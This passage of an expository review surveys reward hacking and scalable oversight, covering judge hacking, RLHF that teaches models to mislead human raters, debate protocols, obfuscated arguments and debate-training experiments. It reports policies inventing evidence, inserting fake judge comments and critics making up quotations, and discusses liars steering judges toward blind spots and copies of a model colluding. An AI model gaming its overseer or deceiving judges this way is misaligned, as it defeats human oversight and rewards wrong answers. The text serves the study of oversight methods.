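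Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the list of criteria in view, then calculated how likely it was to write those answers without the list. The policy's behavior with and without the list becomes more similar as it absorbs what the criteria ask for. In all four main training runs, this similarity peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the training reward was highest at or near the end. Developers could use this method to decide when to stop training, but Mahmoud and colleagues have only tested it on lists of criteria, and it wouldn't reveal that a list is incomplete.

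### Relative scale: a stronger policy with the same overseer

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger policy did not find the reward model's errors sooner. It started out better and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same, which suggests that the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one.

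This is encouraging, but it rests on only two policy sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of how various risks change with scale, notes this limitation and cites earlier evidence that when the reward is misspecified, more capable agents often get higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than weaker ones.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. Mahmoud and colleagues ran their medical experiment with policies of 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings.

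Raychev and colleagues held the judge at 4 billion parameters, varied the policy from 0.6 billion to 8 billion, and found that the effect of policy size depended on the type of judge. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher quality.

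That second result may overstate quality, because quality was measured by a learned gold model's ratings. In one run with a judge that gave only verdicts, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the capability gap or the quality of the judge matters more to judge hacking. Small policies were trained on school math problems, with a reward that depended on whether a judge model marked their solutions correct. In one solution that the strongest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. When a policy with 0.5 billion parameters was trained against a judge with 3 billion, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

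Wang then compared this pair with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a judge of 7 billion. The policy fooled the judge after about 26 training steps in the first pair and about 90 in the second, even though the judge's lead over the policy was larger in the first. Across 12 pairs, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, while the size of the gap between judge and policy had no clear effect. But 12 pairs were too few to determine statistically whether the judge's accuracy or the gap better explains the results. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers that are much weaker than the policy, which is the case that worries people most.

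A more capable policy may be less prone to reward hacking, because it can do more of the real task. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. Capability thus improves both a policy's performance on the real task and its ability to find errors in the reward, and whether it increases reward hacking overall depends on how many errors the overseer leaves.

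Improving the overseer is worthwhile even when it is already stronger than the policy. With the policy held at 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues got their best results from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts. But a stronger overseer can't fix a reward that leaves something out. Even with their strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, an overseer who judges an AI only by a sensor can't account for what the sensor misses.

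### When the overseer is human

In these experiments, models stood in for human overseers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether policies also learn to fool people. They used RLHF to train models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program.

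| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. On the questions, they learned to invent evidence and defend wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them.

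The experiment behind these well-known numbers has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the story. The policy was given only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86–88% of cases. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have detected it if it had. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

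When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, but better evidence of what can happen when the overseer lacks the information to recognize a right answer and the policy can gain approval only by sounding convincing.

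### Helping the overseer keep up

One response is to improve the overseer along with the policy, as in the recursive reward modeling that Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the method as a series of levels. Developers train the first model by ordinary reward modeling, using only human feedback. That model then helps people judge outputs on a harder task, and developers use these assisted judgments to train the next model, which helps with a still harder task. To judge a large program, for example, a person might use one helper that looks for bugs and another that explains what each part does.

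Recursive reward modeling addresses a problem that the law of Gao and colleagues does not cover. Their gold model was correct by definition, whereas real people may prefer an answer that only looks right. The scheme depends on relative difficulty, since judging a helper's work must be easier than judging the original output. It is also vulnerable to scaling down, because a flawed helper at the bottom can distort the feedback for every level above it. Each level still optimizes a proxy, so the true reward at any level can peak and then fall as optimization continues.

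In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested a single step of this idea by training language models to summarize texts and critique the summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When a human-written summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, the critiques raised the detection rate from 27% to 45%, so people still missed more than half of these flaws.

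Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also summaries that were harder to critique. Overall, critiquing improved faster, so larger models were better at finding flaws in their own work. This is promising for relative scale: since the same model writes both the answers and the critiques, the two abilities can grow together. But the trend was less consistent on simpler artificial tasks, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

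They also found that models could often detect a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as models grew. The gap limits the approach because a person can act only on the problems that the critic describes.

Wen and colleagues wrote that most later research on assisting evaluators, with the exception of work by Saunders and colleagues, hadn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to imitate human examples, so nothing rewarded persuasive answers or critiques. They didn't know whether critics would keep up if reinforcement learning trained both the critics and the models that write the answers.

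The story-judging experiments give some reason for caution. Judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict do something close to critiquing. After reinforcement learning, they were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model also gave only verdicts, which may have favored judges of the same kind. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose those from the policies with verdict-only judges 42 times, too close to half to settle the matter.

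## What the theory of debate assumes about debaters and judges

A critique helps an overseer only if the overseer can tell whether it is right. If the critique is also hard to judge, another model could look for flaws in it, and another could look for flaws in those. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this regress into a game between two AIs, here named Alice and Bob:

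1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which one said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself. They may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. After training, the model can answer questions without debating.

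Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has followed one line of argument and heard little of what could be said about the two places. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the judge can tell from that line who would win the full argument. Similarly, an amateur can watch two Go professionals play and learn who is probably better without understanding their moves.

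Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical question but supported the claim with a theorem about ideal players.

### The PSPACE result

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and worked out which problems it could settle with the debaters' help.

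A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve only problems in the class P. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, together they can solve problems in the larger class NP, such as filling in a huge sudoku. Each further round of debate extends this to harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a system for an exponential number of steps. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer.

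The judge can be so weak because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576. The answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her two numbers add up to 82,026, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge tests it. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits directly would be infeasible, but the debate would take only 1,000 splits.

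### The three tests

The theorem looks very robust to scaling up because it allows the debaters unlimited computing power, but it describes a game in which they can only make statements. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that a strong enough AI might talk a person into something dangerous, or hack the software so that both debaters win every time. They hoped that short statements would make manipulation harder and that an opponent would expose either kind of attack. The theorem therefore leaves out a limit on how capable real debaters can be, since they must not be able to escape the game.

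For relative scale, the judge can be exponentially weaker than the debaters as long as it gets the final step right. The debaters need to be roughly equal, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Two copies of the same model are equal in general ability, but lying and refuting are different tasks, so debate is one of the asymmetric games that Garrabrant worried about.

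The theorem is weakest under scaling down, because it assumes optimal play. To refute a false count of primes, Bob needs to know the true count for every range Alice mentions. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the best algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of would take around 2^500 steps, more than any computer could ever carry out. Debate can therefore fail on questions that are too hard for the debaters, but it can also fail when both debaters know the right answer.

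### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination addressed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are flawed arguments split into steps so hard that neither side can locate the flaw.

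Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can quickly show that it isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. Both debaters know that one of these statements is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which nobody has publicly done. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges.

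Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that an honest debater might make, and that is probably true if the dishonest debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They use this claim to support their answer, defend it with another claim of the same kind, and so on, without needing to know which claims are false.

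The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can claim that a long honest argument contains one too. Nearly every step of the obfuscated argument is correct, so the steps the judge checks may all be correct, as they would be in the honest argument. If 1 step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 steps at random finds it only 1% of the time. In the honest arguments about physics, the judge also often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favor the right side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

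They concluded that with debaters of limited power, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. The guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to the class MA, which roughly contains the problems whose answers have short proofs that a fast, randomized algorithm can check. Debate is therefore not robust to scaling down, and it fails harmfully because a lie can win. Making both debaters more capable isn't an obvious solution, because they could find flaws in larger arguments but could also construct larger ones. In the example, choosing a longer number takes the liar little extra effort and makes factoring much harder.

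### Doubly-efficient debate

One repair is to write out the argument in steps that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can then defeat a dishonest one with unlimited power. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps of computation, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict how people would judge any step. Obfuscation therefore fails, because an honest Bob can find an error by reading through the argument.

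People don't always agree, so a more realistic version has Alice predict what share of them would accept each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out, predicting that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of raters grows with the square of K, a measure of how much a small shift in people's judgments can change the final answer. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because it has to measure the share to within a fraction of a percentage point. Tighter constants may be possible, but the number of judgments can be very large even though it doesn't grow with the argument. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, studies whether protocols with a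 single AI can be similarly efficient, but the guarantees described here need two competing debaters.

The larger problem is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay that extends this work, notes that an AI may solve a problem in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people could check might be as long as all of the training data. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 steps and each one expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge, so the full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps and expands only the one that Bob disputes, she writes only 2,000.

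But this saving makes obfuscation possible again. Alice can include steps whose answers neither debater knows, with exactly one of them wrong, and Bob won't know which one to dispute. The essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve such steps by giving her similar problems in which he has secretly planted a solution. This works only in some cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

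1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains from the difference if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.
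4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and later rounds have higher stakes.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can say that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true but no chance that all ten are true, which agrees with the estimator's view that the original claim is false. The prover now has to pick a subclaim where the estimator is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 1 point, so the prover has very little to gain.

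The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ the stability parameter, which measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn a conclusion.

- **Completeness:** If an honest prover can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable enough, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This holds against an estimator with any amount of computing power.
- **Soundness:** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but by a factor that the theorem bounds.

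A prover that is right 70% of the time can receive at most about 70% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest prover, so training should favor correct answers.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. In a ten-step proof, one wrong step makes the proof fail. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two ever go wrong together, the proof fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. Suppose instead that ten studies support a drug, and the conclusion holds as long as more than half of them are right. At least five must then be wrong to overturn it. If each is wrong 1% of the time, this happens at most 2% of the time, so ρ is 2. With five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/64 for the studies and one-millionth for the proof.

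If an argument isn't stable enough, a dishonest estimator can hide a large error in the main claim by spreading it over the subclaims, so that each is only slightly off. An honest prover may then lose while defending a correct claim. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, however, so a dishonest prover still can't gain from an unstable argument. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Developers who overestimate how stable their arguments are will lose some correct answers but won't reward wrong ones, a graceful failure that the original debate protocol lacked. The prover needs only one stable argument for each claim, and training should encourage it to find one. If no stable argument exists, which may be common in mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check formal proofs instead.

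These results come from the corrected version of July 2026. An earlier version defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. The new definition covers every way errors can occur together, including the case where exactly one of ten steps is false.

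The soundness result has practical limits. It proves that a good estimator exists, but the proof's method for constructing one needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. Developers have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator. The bound on the estimator's size also includes the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims but more than 10 billion for ten. This growth is a problem because arguments are often most stable when they combine many pieces of evidence. The guarantee also covers only average payoffs over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to any particular one.

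The protocols differ in how much the honest side must compute compared with its opponent:

| Protocol | Honest side | Dishonest side | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Needs unlimited computing power | May have unlimited computing power | Real debaters can lose to obfuscated arguments |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Needs enough to go through the full argument | May have unlimited computing power | The argument may be too long to write out |
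| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Must know the answer to every subclaim it raises | May have unlimited computing power | The argument must be stable |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | Needs more computing power than the prover | Has a fixed amount of computing power | Training may not find the right estimator |

Prover-estimator debate thus requires an estimator stronger than the prover, instead of evenly matched debaters. Developers can try to meet this requirement because both sides are models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

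### Judges with blind spots

All of these guarantees assume that the judge is right about the final step, at least on average. Asking more judges can average out random mistakes. With a systematic error, most people get the same question wrong, so asking more of them only confirms the wrong answer. Doubly-efficient debate left open how to deal with a judge who is wrong about some set of questions.

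More capable debaters don't solve this problem and may make it worse, because debaters influence which question reaches the judge. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1 question in 1,000. A capable liar can look for an argument that ends on that question, just as a suggester that produces many plans is more likely to find one that fools the verifier. The honest debater may see what is happening and still lose. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes this as steering arguments toward the judge's cognitive blind spots. The minimum ability the judge needs therefore rises as debaters get better at finding such arguments, so it is a matter of relative scale. There is already evidence that judges are vulnerable. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6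 percentage points.

Irving regards debate as a faster way to evaluate an argument that people could in principle check branch by branch. He therefore asks separately whether the full check would give a safe result even with small disturbances, and whether training for debate leads to such a result. If people are systematically biased, the full check may be unsafe however well the training works.

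A post by Irving for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes a change to the rules that might help. Alice tries to convince the judge of a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in any ε fraction of the judge's answers. The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start and consults it afresh each time, so that he can't change his mind about which answers to overrule. Sampling questions at random shows whether the copy overrules too many.

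Like the stability condition, this rule rejects some correct arguments to keep out false ones. It also depends on which questions ε is measured on. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask them very strange questions that come mostly from that 1%. One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could give some idea. He said developers could also raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this would set ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

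Another remedy is a jury, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of 7 is right 71% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if a shared bias reduces each juror's chance to 40% on some question, those majorities are right only 29% and 2% of the time. A larger jury then makes a wrong verdict more likely, which is why Voudouris recommends juries only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

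*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how correlated errors limit the benefit of adding jurors. If the errors of K jurors have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K times that of a single juror's error, so the jurors are worth about K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, 7 jurors are worth about 4 independent ones. No jury can be worth more than 10 independent jurors at that correlation, or more than 2 if r is 0.5.

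Correlated errors are a particular concern for panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the panel, because the others mostly repeated one another's mistakes. People may be more varied. Carro, Mester and colleagues found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that voting helped human judges, while larger panels of models brought no significant gain. But jurors without specialist knowledge may all misunderstand a technical argument in the same way, so a human jury needs different kinds of expertise as well as more members.

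## What experiments on debate show about capability gaps

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't read the text under discussion. Carro and colleagues report that in another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, judges could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

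*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical experiment with a hidden text. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show verified quotes from it to a judge who hasn't read it. This judge lacks information but may be as capable as the debaters. The overseer of a very capable AI may instead have all the evidence but not be capable enough to understand it. Most of the 2026 experiments therefore use a judge that is weaker than the debaters but can see the whole task.

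### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak model grade a stronger model's answers. The stronger model played both the proposer, which wrote an answer and argued for it, and the critic, which said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer and no critic replied.

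The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. The researchers could check all the answers automatically. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never catches a mistake.

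| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
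| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The capability gap, measured by how many problems each model solves alone, doesn't explain this pattern. On the programming problems, the judge was 8.5 percentage points behind the debater in the pairing that benefited, and 8.7 and 13.2 points behind in the two that didn't. The largest gap, 50 points, was between the two Gemini models, and debate helped there.

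Whether debate helped depended on how good the models were at their roles. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. The judges in the successful pairings also usually checked the answer for themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic, because it summarized what the critic said without testing it.

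Debate therefore has a problem with scaling down, because it adds nothing when the critic is no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, or when the judge can't or won't check what the critic says. In these experiments, judges in such cases still did no worse than under consultancy. Where debate did help, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. This is the more useful kind of improvement if the verdicts are used as a training reward, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

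Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairings. The conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether failing only one would be enough to prevent a benefit.

*When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), an update by the same researchers, adds math problems and covers eight combinations of models and task. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. The gpt-oss models gained on math but not on programming, so a judge can be above the floor for one task and below it for another.

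The update also raises doubts about how much the successful judges were checking. On the programming problems, the recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge (roughly the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution independently, in which case its verdicts are only as reliable as the critic's.

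A commenter on the update objected that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, and that the setup sounded more like an elaborate grader than a debate. The researchers accepted that their version is collaborative. Their results show what a capable critic can contribute without being trained to win, but not what happens when its reward depends on persuading the judge.

### Training a policy against a weaker judge

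Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person supplies the reward. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge:

1. The policy, playing Alice, writes a solution.
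2. The same policy, playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

The judge stayed fixed while the policy trained. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed the judge, so a capability gap opened during training, as it might when developers use an older model to train its successor.

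The researchers compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution. They also trained one policy on the true answers to see how much improvement was possible. In the debate and baseline runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, the judge's reward kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

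With Bob as the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so adding Bob recovered about 45% of what the baseline lost by relying on the judge (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

Two points of accuracy is a modest gain, and it comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. Without known answers, developers may train well past the peak. Doing so did much less harm with debate in the experiment, although debate took more training steps to reach its peak.

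Another experiment suggests why policies learn to fool a judge so readily. The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The policy trained on true answers then did much worse on new problems than on those it had practiced. This gap in reward was much smaller for the policy trained against the judge. A trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps only with certain kinds of problem. So reducing the number of problems on which a policy can cheat may not be enough to prevent cheating.

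### Making the judge weaker

To test debate with a larger capability gap, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared three versions of the game, in which the judge saw Alice's solution alone, the solution with Bob's critique, or both followed by a rebuttal from Alice.

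The baseline policy fooled the weakened judge sooner than the normal one. Adding the critique helped, and adding the rebuttal helped more. With both, training with the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

An extra round can thus make up for part of a capability gap by using the policy's own ability to help the judge. This is encouraging for robustness to relative scale, because the help can improve as the policy does. But the test is limited, since the gap came only from handicapping a model from the same family, and a much more capable policy might mislead a judge in ways these models never attempted.

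The arguments were worse than one would expect from the accuracy figures. With the weakened judge, Bob often made up quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In her rebuttals, Alice answered with accusations and text in capitals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after the rebuttal.

Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They describe this as a fairly mild test and left testing policies that had already learned to misbehave to later work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that debate is an accurate source of reward only if both sides try to win. Two copies of a misaligned model could cooperate to fool the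 judge. The researchers' plan depends on starting with a model that doesn't cooperate in this way, and on rewards that keep it from learning to.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The researchers got these results only after limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalized Bob for exceeding a word limit, but didn't limit his private reasoning. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words worked about equally well.

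Alice and Bob were the same model, but their roles made the game asymmetric, which is what had worried Garrabrant. Alice has to write a solution that will survive any critique, while Bob can tailor his critique to the solution she has written. Developers who use two copies of one model therefore have to check which side wins and whether it is the right one.

If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she earns no more for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, so the reward carries no information. A GAN has a similar problem when its discriminator gets too far ahead of the generator. Here, though, Bob was winning against correct solutions too, so he was overpowering Alice without being more accurate.

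The word limit restores the balance by handicapping Bob. It stops him from overwhelming the judge, but it may also stop him from exposing a real flaw, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The right limit probably depends on the judge and the policy. At 150 words, Bob was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable. A more persuasive critic might need a tighter limit, which would leave even less room for honest explanation. Debate with a word limit is therefore not yet robust to relative scale, because someone has to keep adjusting the limit as the models improve. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way, and they suggest looking for other rules or using stronger judges.

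Another experiment shows how much the judge limits the critic's learning. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob, the critic, using the true answers. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether Alice was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. A critic may know that a solution is wrong long before it can convince a weaker judge, either because the judge's verdict is hard to change or because its votes are too noisy to learn from.

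Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty, but they were disappointed by how often he relied on bold type, capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on claims about 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 debated a copy of itself, with one side assigned a true statement and the other a false one. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. The human experiments had 507 participants in total, and about half started with a mistaken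 general belief about the topic.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
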